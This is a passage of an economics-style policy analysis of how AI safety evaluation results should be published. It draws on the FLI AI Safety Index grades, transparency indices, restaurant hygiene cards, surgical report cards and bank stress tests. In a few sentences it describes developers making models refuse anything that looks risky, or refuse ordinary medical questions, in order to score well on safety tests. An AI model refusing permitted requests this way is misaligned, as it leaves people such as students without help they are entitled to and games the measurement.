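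Their measure of welfare includes the savings on private information, which suits a market where the people who pay for information also suffer from mistakes. In AI, developers pay for the tests, but many of the accidents harm other people. If each unit of squared error also caused outsiders a loss of 1, the vague score would raise the combined loss from 2.25 to 3.35, even though developers would be better off.

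Published scores can crowd out developers' own testing even when developers have no wish to match one another. Suppose a developer bears only a quarter of the harm from its mistakes, so it tests to a precision of 1 when 2 would be best for society. If an evaluator then publishes a score with a precision of 0.5, the developer cuts the precision of its own testing to 0.5. The total is still 1, so the score has not made the public any safer.

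These results assume that every unit of precision costs the same. If the cost per unit rises steeply as a developer tests more, β changes less and the error moves towards the values in the column with fixed tests. A vague score can then leave developers worse off too.

Public information can also lead people to gather more of their own. Aoyagi (2024), in *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, finds that traders' demand for private information about an asset first rises and then falls as public information improves. In a laboratory experiment, *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) found that people who started out leaning towards one answer bought more information when they knew they would get some free later, possibly because one result could not have changed their minds but two together might. Likewise, a developer that is fairly sure its model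 is safe may see little point in another internal test unless it expects an outside result that, combined with its own, could change its decision.

### Tests that developers need anyway

None of these papers studied AI developers, and some of developers' testing is hard to crowd out. A company that trains a model has to measure whether each change improves it, so it will know a lot about the model's general abilities whatever an evaluator publishes, and β can't fall below some minimum for those abilities. Truong and colleagues note that developers often have private benchmarks that evaluators lack, and that OpenAI has invested in creating new ones, such as FrontierMath.

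Companies are more likely to drop their own tests of safeguards and rare dangers. A company can build and sell a chatbot without knowing whether it would help someone make a weapon, and finding out may take outside experts and weeks of work. If a government institute is going to run that test on the same model anyway, the company could reasonably decide not to pay for its own. It has less reason to skip the test if the institute tests only a rival's model, because the result is then weaker evidence about the company's own model.

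Companies also have less reason to cut their own tests when an evaluator doesn't announce its topics in advance, because they don't know whether the public test will cover the same dangers. Truong and colleagues' hidden test works because of the same uncertainty.

A public ranking can also make a developer test more, as Meta did with its 27 private versions, but Meta's extra testing used the same test. A developer that copies the public test will miss the same dangers, so it could spend more on testing than ever without learning more about them.

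## What have firms done after their safety scores were published?

The Future of Life Institute published four editions of its AI Safety Index between December 2024 and July 2026, so anyone can check what each company did between grades. It is much harder to tell whether the grades made a difference, because there is no group of similar ungraded companies to compare. Economists who had such comparison groups for restaurants, hospitals and polluting companies found that a published rating can improve how firms behave, but that firms sometimes improve only the rating.

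### Four rounds of grades

The Future of Life Institute has used broadly the same method since its first index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), though the number of companies, indicators and reviewers has changed with each edition. Its staff collect public evidence about each company and send it a questionnaire. Outside experts then grade the company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The overall score is the average of the six grades, on a scale where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

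| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Who answered the questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Zhipu AI |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI. The next table gives each company's overall grade and score.

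| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
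| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story from the news agency AFP about the July 2026 edition, mistakenly swaps two firms, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The Future of Life Institute's report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. All the published grades fit a rule of rounding down, with 2.3 needed for a C+. Under that rule, OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03.

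For the six companies in all four editions, the average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. Most of the improvement came in the first year, and it may or may not reflect pressure from the grades. The later fall is mostly due to xAI, whose score dropped by 0.52.

### More companies answer the questions

More firms now answer the index's questionnaire, and this is the change most attributable to the index, because the questionnaire would not exist without it. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. A year later, all of them except Meta answered. In the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) counted five companies taking part "for the first time", but three of them had answered an earlier edition.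 Meta joined in 2026, after the institute advised it to the previous December.

In the index's first edition, a company that didn't answer lost one grade step in one of the six areas, or about 0.3 points, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05. That penalty alone seems unlikely to have persuaded any company to answer. The larger incentive may be that answering lets a company show reviewers unpublished evidence, which can raise its grades in other areas.

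Disclosure can also give reviewers something to criticise. OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model. It disclosed that some outside tests finished only after staff had been using the model widely for a while. Reviewers objected, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. The companies that said nothing avoided that criticism, so silence worked better for them than we would expect from the unravelling argument.

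DeepSeek has ignored the questionnaire in three editions, Alibaba Cloud in two, and Mistral in the only one that included it. xAI answered the first three times but not in 2026. Its grade for sharing information then fell from C to D, although the questionnaire was only one of ten indicators in that area.

### Which advice companies followed

Each edition recommends improvements to individual companies, so readers can compare the July 2025 advice with what the institute found a year later.

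| Company | Advice in July 2025 | What the institute found in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | It had published a policy |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | It had not published one |
| Meta | Publish its full whistleblowing policy and report more safety tests | It had run more tests but not published the policy |
| xAI | Publish its full whistleblowing policy and strengthen its draft safety framework | It had published a framework but no whistleblowing policy |
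| Zhipu AI | Publish the safety framework it had promised | It had not published one |
| DeepSeek | Develop and publish a safety framework | It had not published one |

OpenAI is missing because the advice it received, which included rebuilding its safety team, is harder to check. The Future of Life Institute also asked every company to publish a first concrete plan for controlling the superhuman AI the companies hoped to build. A year later, reviewers found no credible plan at any company, and the best grade in that area was a D+.

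Companies acted more often on advice that was easier to follow. Publishing a document takes some legal work, whereas a plan for controlling superhuman AI would require research that may not succeed. But companies did not always follow the easier advice, and only one of the four told to publish a whistleblowing policy did so within the year.

xAI's safety framework also shows how easily one can give an index too much credit. All six companies in the first edition had pledged to write such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before they received a grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the time the first edition came out. Later publications may have been slow fulfilment of the Seoul pledge. Zhipu AI made the same pledge and received the same sort of advice as xAI, but had still not published a framework two years later.

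### Why did Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy?

By November 2025, four months after the institute's advice, Anthropic had told the institute that it planned to share more of its whistleblowing policy soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The next grades came out on 2 December. Sixteen days later, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, responded to Anthropic's new policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy described earlier.

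The December grades could not have caused Anthropic's decision, because it had announced its plan before they came out. The July advice could have, but Anthropic was under pressure from several directions:

- AIWI had been lobbying companies to publish their policies, both publicly and in private, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports.
- California had passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI that protects whistleblowers and took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed it in September 2025.
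- The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of good practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).
- The scandal over OpenAI's restrictive clauses, mentioned earlier, had broken in May 2024, and Anthropic had publicly renounced such clauses two months later, before the index existed.

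These pressures also overlap. AIWI's appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cites the index's finding that most companies keep their policies private, and AIWI supported the institute's research on the quality of the policies. If a campaigner used the grade to persuade Anthropic, both the grade and the campaign contributed to the change, and it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

Companies can also react to such pressure with hostility. The Information reports that an unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

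A published policy can still be weak. Transformer notes that OpenAI's policy lacks detail on protections for employees, and that its reporting channels run through the legal team that would defend the company. For this reason, the index grades quality separately from transparency. Reviewers found that even the best policies contain little about how a company will investigate a complaint, and that companies often treat critics worse than their policies require. Meta received a lower grade because it was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

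### The retreat from promises to pause

In July 2026 the institute reported that the companies with the best grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. These pledges were among the most important commitments.

OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers judged that Meta had also backed away. Anthropic's new commitments, described earlier, mostly depend on what its rivals do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before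 governments have built a durable replacement.

The index had assessed these four companies since its first edition, which suggests that the threat of a worse grade influences them less than the fear of falling behind a rival. The index might still have slowed the retreat, and nobody can observe how far the companies would have gone without it. But the penalty for retreating was small. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026, even though the July edition criticised the company for weakening the framework.

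Part of the explanation may be a change in what the reviewers graded. In 2024, the safety frameworks area had a separate indicator for promises to pause under certain conditions. Later editions replaced the old indicators with four broad ones covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. A company can improve on most of these while dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic had added detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports, and reviewers evidently thought these gains outweighed the loss. Because the grade combines the pause commitment with many others, the commitment itself is a better guide to whether a company would stop in an emergency.

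Anthropic says in *Voluntary Commitments* that it updated the policy to reflect its current understanding of AI and how to reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't mention a safety grade there or in its longer explanation about competitors. It is hard to find developers publicly crediting a published grade for a change. This is only weak evidence that grades don't matter, because a company that changed its policy to avoid embarrassment probably wouldn't want to say so.

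### Mistral's objection

When AFP asked the French company Mistral about its last place in the index, Mistral said the framework doesn't suit how it develops AI. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the questionnaire without getting an answer.

Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder when users have the model on their own computers. Reviewers of the first edition also criticised Meta for releasing its models' weights. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek release open models too, and all of them rank below the four American companies at the top. But the scoring framework can't explain Mistral's whole result. A company can publish a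 safety framework, a governance structure or a whistleblowing policy however it distributes its models, and Mistral had published none of these. Z.ai scored more than twice as many points as Mistral, even though it also releases open models.

A company that rejects the measure has less reason to improve its score, and customers who agree with the company have less reason to care about the score. Grades probably work best on companies that want the graders' approval. Anthropic may be one of these, while Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the extreme risks that the index emphasises.

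### Transparency scores rise and fall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. For its first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) checked whether developers had published each of 100 facts about their main model, such as the source of its training data, and gave one point for each fact published.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
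| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, an open research project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The rise in 2024 is the most direct evidence that an index can change what AI developers disclose. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked developers to submit a report on all 100 points and then published it. The average developer disclosed information on 16.6 points that had not been public before. These disclosures account for much of the 21-point rise, though some of it reflects which developers took part.

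Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. It also finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. But the 18-point fall exaggerates how much more secretive individual companies became, because the 2025 scores used new indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and lacked several earlier participants.

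The researchers noticed that leading developers such as Google and OpenAI ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, a ranking can motivate companies to avoid the lowest scores without making them compete for the highest.

### Why a change after a grade proves little

Suppose a company gets a D, improves over the next six months, and then gets a C. The grade may have caused the improvement, but there are at least four other explanations.

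The company may have planned the change already, or made it because of a new law. Both were possible with Anthropic's whistleblowing policy.

Changes in DeepSeek's score may reflect changes in the graders rather than in the company. The score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, from 0.37 to 1.02, and then fell by more than half. The progress the institute noted in December was modest: employees had become more outspoken about risks, and the company had helped set standards. But the December edition also included an explanation of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, a researcher from Beijing, had joined the panel. By July 2026, two reviewers had left and one had joined. Only four people have served on all four panels.

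Some changes in scores may be due to chance. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagree. If four reviewers grade each area and a single grade is typically off by one point, the average over six areas will typically be off by about 0.2 points, even if the errors are independent. Between the last two editions, the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points.

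Chance also makes low-scoring companies appear to improve. If half of the variation in scores reflects real differences and half is error, a company that scores one point below average will, on average, score half a point below it the next time, even if it has changed nothing. This effect is called *regression to the mean*. A study of only low-scoring companies would therefore find improvement almost every time.

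A comparison group deals with most of these problems. If graded and ungraded companies face the same laws and the same news, the difference in how much they change is a better estimate of the grades' effect. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if graded companies improve by 0.5 points and ungraded ones by 0.3, the estimated effect of the grades is 0.2 points. The method relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grades.

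The AI Safety Index covers nearly every leading developer, so there are few comparable companies outside it to compare them with. A researcher could instead check whether the practices the index grades improve more than ungraded practices at the same company. But the institute chooses indicators for which it can find evidence, so the graded practices tend to be public ones, and companies may be more likely to improve those anyway, for example because customers ask about them.

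### Restaurants with a grade in the window

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade card to put in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others left it voluntary, at least at first. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences to estimate the cards' effects.

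"The Effect of Information on Product Quality" found that inspection scores rose by roughly 5% where restaurants had to display a hygiene grade card, and by slightly less where display was voluntary. Customers also responded to the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, but fell by 1% at those with a C.

Inspection scores may have risen because inspectors became more generous rather than because kitchens became cleaner. An unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90 once the cards were in use, perhaps because inspectors didn't want to deny them an A over one point. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning, which don't depend on how generously inspectors score. Admissions fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California, more than they could explain by customers moving to cleaner restaurants.

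This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure, but it did not hold up when researchers retested it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data on hospital admissions and on illnesses that doctors must report. They discovered that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Illness there was therefore unusually high to begin with and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants, they found the same "effect".

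The rest of California was a poor comparison group because it hadn't had the same outbreak. The cards may still have changed which restaurants people chose, but there is no longer good evidence that they reduced illness. A study of AI grades, with only nine companies and four editions to compare, is likely to contain mistakes that are harder to detect than this one.

### Surgeons who turned patients away

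In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. New York's adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, and supporters of publication credited it for the drop.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) suspected that surgeons might be avoiding risky patients. A surgeon can see signs of frailty that don't appear in official data, so adjusting death rates for recorded risks can't completely remove the temptation. Suppose a surgeon operates on 50 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 50 with a 9% risk, and the two groups look the same in the official data. On average, 5% of the patients die. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk patients, the death rate falls to 3.7%, although the surgery is no better.

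*Is More Information Better?* compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, from 1987 to 1994. It covered everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery. Including all heart attack patients was crucial because the surgical statistics leave out patients whom surgeons turn away.

After the report cards appeared, patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than those in other states. They were about 4% to 5% less ill than otherwise expected, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. More heart attack patients had a bypass, but the increase was among the healthier ones. One benefit was that severely ill patients became more likely to have their surgery at teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them.

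Overall, costs went up and health got worse, mainly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Hospitals may have improved their surgery later, and the study would not have captured that.

### Polluters with bad ratings

KLD, a rating agency, advised investors who wanted to avoid socially irresponsible companies. In the early 2000s it began rating many more companies, mainly to cover larger stock indices. The newly rated companies had not asked for a rating or earned one by changing their behaviour, so researchers could treat the expansion as a natural experiment.

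In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) tracked several hundred companies' toxic emissions, using the reports that American factories must file with the government. Companies that received a poor environmental rating later improved more than those with a better rating or none. The response was strongest where improvement was cheap or where companies expected to gain more from it, as in heavily regulated industries.

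Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern if companies received poor ratings after a year of unusually high emissions, but it would less easily explain why the response depended on cost and regulation. Emissions were also a better measure of improvement than the rating, because a company couldn't reduce them by writing a better policy document, though it could misreport them.

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) found that KLD's criticisms of companies summarized past pollution fairly well and helped somewhat to predict future pollution, but its praise did not help predict future pollution or violations. The AI Safety Index likewise credits companies for good policies and marks them down for harm, and its reviewers noted how often companies' conduct fell short of their public statements.

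### What carries over to nine AI developers

The three markets differ from AI in several ways that affect what grades can do and what researchers can learn about them.

| | Restaurants | Heart surgery | Environmental ratings | AI safety grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives a rating | Thousands of restaurants | Hospitals and surgeons in two states | Hundreds of companies | Nine companies |
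| Comparison group | Rest of California | Other states | Companies with better ratings or none | Almost none |
| Independent measure of harm | Food poisoning | Patients' later health | Toxic emissions | Reported incidents |
| Way to improve the rating without reducing harm | Benefit from a generous inspector | Avoid risky patients | Misreport emissions | Publish better documents or train for the tests |

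The strongest parallel is with surgery. Some of the safety benchmarks in the index reward models for refusing dangerous requests. A developer can raise its score by making its model refuse anything that looks risky, which is easier than teaching it to tell a terrorist from a biology student. The student is then refused help, like the patients whom surgeons turned away. A good test would also count refusals of harmless requests, just as Dranove and colleagues counted the patients who didn't get surgery. The index does include a benchmark for whether refusals are appropriate.

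Restaurants are less similar to AI developers. Diners saw the grade card while choosing where to eat and could walk to the restaurant next door. An AI company's customers have to find the grade online, and a business that has built its software around one model may need months to switch. If restaurants cleaned their kitchens for 5.7% more revenue, a developer would need a comparable reward, and nobody has shown that a better safety grade increases an AI company's sales.

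The results for polluters fit what AI companies have done so far. The AI companies published some documents, which was cheap, and withdrew promises to pause, which could have been very expensive to keep. In Chatterji and Toffel's study, regulation made companies more responsive to ratings, so new laws in California and Europe might make AI grades more effective. But these laws will make it harder to tell how much of any improvement is due to the grades.

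AI developers are few and watch one another closely, so a grade given to one can affect how the others behave. None of the three studies had this problem to the same extent. A restaurant in Los Angeles had no reason to react to grades in San Francisco, so other counties could serve as a comparison. If a good grade led one AI developer to tighten its safeguards and an ungraded rival copied it, the two would look equally improved, and a researcher comparing them would conclude that the grade had no effect. If the graded developer slowed down and the rival sped up to take its customers, the comparison would make the grade look helpful even if the industry as a whole had become less safe.

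## What should be published, to whom and in how much detail?

Most of the models so far compare publishing a result with keeping it secret, but an evaluator has more options. It can tell everyone or only some developers, give an exact score or a rough grade, and report before an AI model's release or long after.

### Five decisions in one

An evaluator that publishes a result decides who will see it, what it is about, how much detail to give, when to release it and whether others can check it. There are reasons to go either way on each of these decisions, as discussed in earlier sections.

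| Decision | Reason to reveal more | Reason to reveal less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Developers can delay together more easily if each knows that the others have seen the warning | If all developers follow a vague score, their precautions may fit the danger less well than without it |
| Content | Developers learn about dangers that their models share | Capability results also show who is close to the lead and how much a model could earn |
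| Detail | Readers can judge a result better if they know how many tests the evaluator ran, and how | Developers can train for questions they have seen, and attackers can pick out the weakest company |
| Timing | An early warning can stop a dangerous release | A developer that learns of a close rival may cut its own testing short |
| Verification | Rivals are more likely to believe a warning that they can check | The evidence may contain trade secrets or help people misuse the model |

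The decisions also affect one another. For example, if the evaluator keeps its test questions secret, outsiders cannot check the test unless the evaluator shows the questions to somebody they trust.

### Telling only some of the developers

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, added the choice of audience to Morris and Shin's beauty contest. They had central banks in mind, but the calculation works the same way for developers. Suppose that only a share P of developers sees the public score, and that those who see it know this. The others rely on their own tests. A developer with the score then knows that many of its rivals can't react to it, so the score is less useful for predicting what they will do. It gives the score a weight of

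α/(α + (1 − rP)β)

This is the earlier formula with rP in place of r, so telling half of the developers reduces overreaction as much as halving their motive to match would. The drawback is that the other half learn nothing. In their 2006 working paper, Cornand and Heinemann show that the average squared error is lowest when the share is

P* = (α + β)/(3rβ)

or when everybody sees the score, if the formula gives more than 1. In the running example, with α = 0.1, β = 1 and r = 3/4, the best share is 1.1/2.25, or 49%. That is four or five of nine developers. The next table gives the best share for more precise scores too.

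| Precision of public score (α) | Best share of developers to tell | Squared error at the best share | Squared error if nobody sees it | Squared error if everybody sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 49% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

When a publisher can choose its audience, a more precise score always helps. Cornand and Heinemann therefore conclude that the publisher should sometimes give a result to fewer people, but should never deliberately make it less precise. It should tell everyone if r is below 1/3, or if the score is at least twice as precise as private tests.

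For the vague score, limiting the audience is much better than full publication but barely better than silence. Compared with silence, it cuts the error only from 1.00 to 0.97, and if more than 73% of developers see the score, silence is better. It also hurts the developers left out. In the matching contest, each of them can expect a loss of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if nobody has the score and 0.33 if everybody does, while developers with the score lose only 0.14. A government institute would find it hard to justify telling OpenAI and not Mistral. It could choose the recipients by lot without changing the formula, but half of the developers would still be worse off each time.

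The case for a limited audience also depends on society gaining nothing when developers match each other's actions. If society does benefit, it may be better to tell everyone. A limited audience works especially badly for a warning meant to start a joint pause, because developers need to know that their rivals have received the warning.

Keeping the audience small may also be difficult. Cornand and Heinemann suggest that central banks could brief a few journalists, give speeches without publishing the text, or put information deep inside a website. Among nine companies that watch one another closely, an alarming test result would probably leak. Cornand and Heinemann give two reasons why leaks may matter less than expected. First, someone who hears a result privately doesn't know who else has heard it, so a leak rarely creates common knowledge. Second, recipients often prefer to keep their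 advantage. In their simulations, a recipient gained from a wider audience only if private information was more precise than the public signal, the motive to match was strong, and the recipient's own information differed greatly from the signal. The running example meets the first two conditions, so a developer whose own tests strongly contradict the score could have a reason to leak it.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by sending each developer a confidential report on its own AI system. That raises β rather than α, and in this model better private information always helps.

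### Why a bank regulator might publish only a pass or fail

Regulators use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could survive a crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, they had to decide how much of the results to publish. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) shows that publishing a rough grade can be better than publishing either the full results or nothing.

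In their model, a bank is in trouble if it ends up with less than a certain amount of cash, perhaps because its depositors will panic. It owns a risky asset, which it can keep or sell to investors for a fixed price, equal to what they expect the asset to be worth. Selling works like insurance, because the bank no longer depends on how the asset turns out.

Suppose five banks each need 100. The regulator expects their assets to yield 120, 110, 90, 80 and 50, but luck can add or subtract up to 60, with every amount equally likely. At first, neither the banks nor the investors know which bank is which.

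| What the regulator publishes | Banks that can sell for at least 100 | Expected number of banks in trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 2.9 |
| The expected yield of every bank's asset | 120 and 110 | 2.2 |
| A pass for the top four and a fail for the last | 120, 110, 90 and 80 | 0.9 |

If the regulator publishes nothing, investors offer each bank the average of 90. That isn't enough to save any bank, so they all keep their assets and hope for luck. If it publishes full results, the two strongest banks can sell for enough to be safe, but the other three can't. If it publishes only which banks pass, the four that pass have assets worth 100 on average, so investors pay 100 for each. The banks at 90 and 80 are safe only because investors can't distinguish them from the stronger two. Economists call it the *Hirshleifer effect* when disclosure destroys this kind of insurance.

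Disclosure may be unnecessary in better times. If the weakest bank's asset were worth 100 instead of 50, the five banks' assets would average 100, and all five banks could sell without any disclosure. Publishing full results would then expose the banks with assets worth 90 and 80, for no benefit.

The regulator needs finer grades if the banks know their own strength. Suppose a bank gains an extra 30 from having at least 100. The strongest bank has only a one in three chance of falling short, so it values the insurance at 10 and won't sell for less than 110. The other banks that passed are worth only 93 on average, so the arrangement fails without it. Three grades work better: the top for the bank at 120, the middle for those at 110 and 90, and the lowest for the rest. The expected number of banks in trouble is then 1.6, which is worse than 0.9 but better than with full results.

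### What changes when the grade is for an AI model

Passing a test makes a weak bank safer because investors take over its risk. A weak AI model that passes remains as dangerous as before and may attract customers who now use it less carefully. Goldstein and Leitner's argument for hiding weak performers among strong ones therefore does not carry over to most AI safety results. The closest parallel would be a shared insurance scheme in which every developer pays the same premium. Detailed scores would raise the premium for the riskiest developers and might break up the scheme, but they would also give those developers a reason to become safer. Goldstein and Leitner's model leaves out this benefit because its banks cannot improve their assets.

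Rough grades may suit AI for a different reason. If an evaluator reports only that two AI systems have passed a threshold, neither developer learns that they are almost tied. The race models predict the most corner-cutting when developers are that close. The drawback is that developers have no reason to do more than pass, and evaluators may be tempted to raise a score that falls just short, as some restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles may have done.

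Economists who have reviewed the debate about bank stress tests mostly favour publishing the results. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, Goldstein and Sapra (2014) list several drawbacks: banks may behave worse in order to look good, markets may overreact to the news, and traders may collect less information of their own, leaving regulators less to learn from. They still favour disclosure overall because it makes the financial system more stable. According to the business school Chicago Booth, they advise regulators to keep the models behind the tests secret so that banks can't prepare for them, but to publish each bank's risks in detail, by type of asset, country and maturity, so that readers can judge whether a bank has cheated to pass.

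For AI, the equivalent would be to keep the questions secret but publish separate results for each kind of danger, along with the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were on. An overall grade would not show that a model which is very good at refusing to help with weapons is very poorly protected against theft.

Secret tests can also discourage useful behavior. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams find that banks may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing a test they can't see. An AI developer might similarly make its model refuse ordinary medical questions in case the evaluator counts the answers as dangerous. Leitner and Williams say that a regulator can solve this problem by making the test easier, but that revealing part of the test may still be better. An AI evaluator could publish examples of requests that a model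 should answer while keeping the dangerous ones secret.

Regulators also depend on what banks tell them. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares keeping results confidential with publishing them. Confidentiality can encourage banks to be honest, but only if the regulator is then lenient with those that admit problems. The paper's model favours disclosure when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate. Morris and Shin's model favours withholding information in that case, because an inaccurate public signal is the one most likely to do harm. The conclusions differ because the first model is about how to get honest information from banks, while the second is about how readers use what the regulator publishes. An AI evaluator with weak tests has to deal with both problems.

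In *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti object to any withholding of individual banks' results. They were responding to the Federal Reserve's plan to limit what it published about banks during the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that disclosure is the main point of a stress test and that anything less than full transparency risks instability. They were defending the credibility of the whole testing programme. Goldstein and Leitner take that credibility for granted by assuming that the regulator keeps to its announced rule.

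### Four ways to handle a result

An AI evaluator could publish everything, publish a summary that states the uncertainty, report confidentially to a government, or share results among developers under agreed rules.

| Arrangement | Who sees the result | Best reason for it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Everyone | The public can hold developers and officials to account | Rivals, thieves and other attackers see it too |
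| Summary with uncertainty | Everyone, in less detail | Readers learn how far to trust the result | The author of the summary decides what to leave out |
| Confidential report to government | Officials | Officials can act without setting off a race | The public can't tell whether they did |
| Sharing among developers | Developers that take part, and perhaps some experts | Those who build the models learn of dangers quickly | People outside the industry have little say |

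Accountability is the strongest argument for full publication, and most of the models leave it out. They include developers' payoffs, but many of the people who would suffer from an accident neither build AI nor buy it. A patient in a hospital whose computers have been shut down by an AI-assisted attack had no say in how careful the developer was. Published results let such people demand new laws, sue a company, or vote out officials who ignored a warning. There is also a case in principle for telling people about serious risks that others impose on them, even if doing so doesn't change what any developer does.

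In the running example, publishing the vague score to everyone raises the squared error from 1.00 to 1.33. In an earlier example, the wish to win customers left every developer's precaution 1.5 points too low, which adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the error. If publication also brought enough public pressure to raise every developer's precaution by just over 0.11 points, the two effects would cancel out, and any larger rise would make publication worthwhile. The calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that overreaction is a weak argument for secrecy when developers are already much less careful than they should be.

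Full publication is hardest to defend for information that directly helps an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard. People can hold a developer to account without having the method, as long as they know it exists and whether the developer has fixed the problem.

A summary can leave out such methods and state how uncertain the result is. The models suggest that stating the uncertainty matters a great deal, because they assume that everyone knows the score's precision, and outcomes are much worse if people don't. If developers treat the vague score as being as precise as their own tests, then at r = 3/4 they give it 80% of the weight and their squared error rises to 6.4, almost five times what it would be if they knew how vague the score was. An evaluator could reduce this error by printing "8, typically off by about 3 points" instead of "8". That may not remove the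 error, since Cornand and Baeriswyl's participants gave the vaguest public signal more than three times its proper weight.

The summary should also list what the test didn't cover, which a margin of error doesn't show. This arrangement works best if someone outside the developer, with access to the full results, writes or approves the summary.

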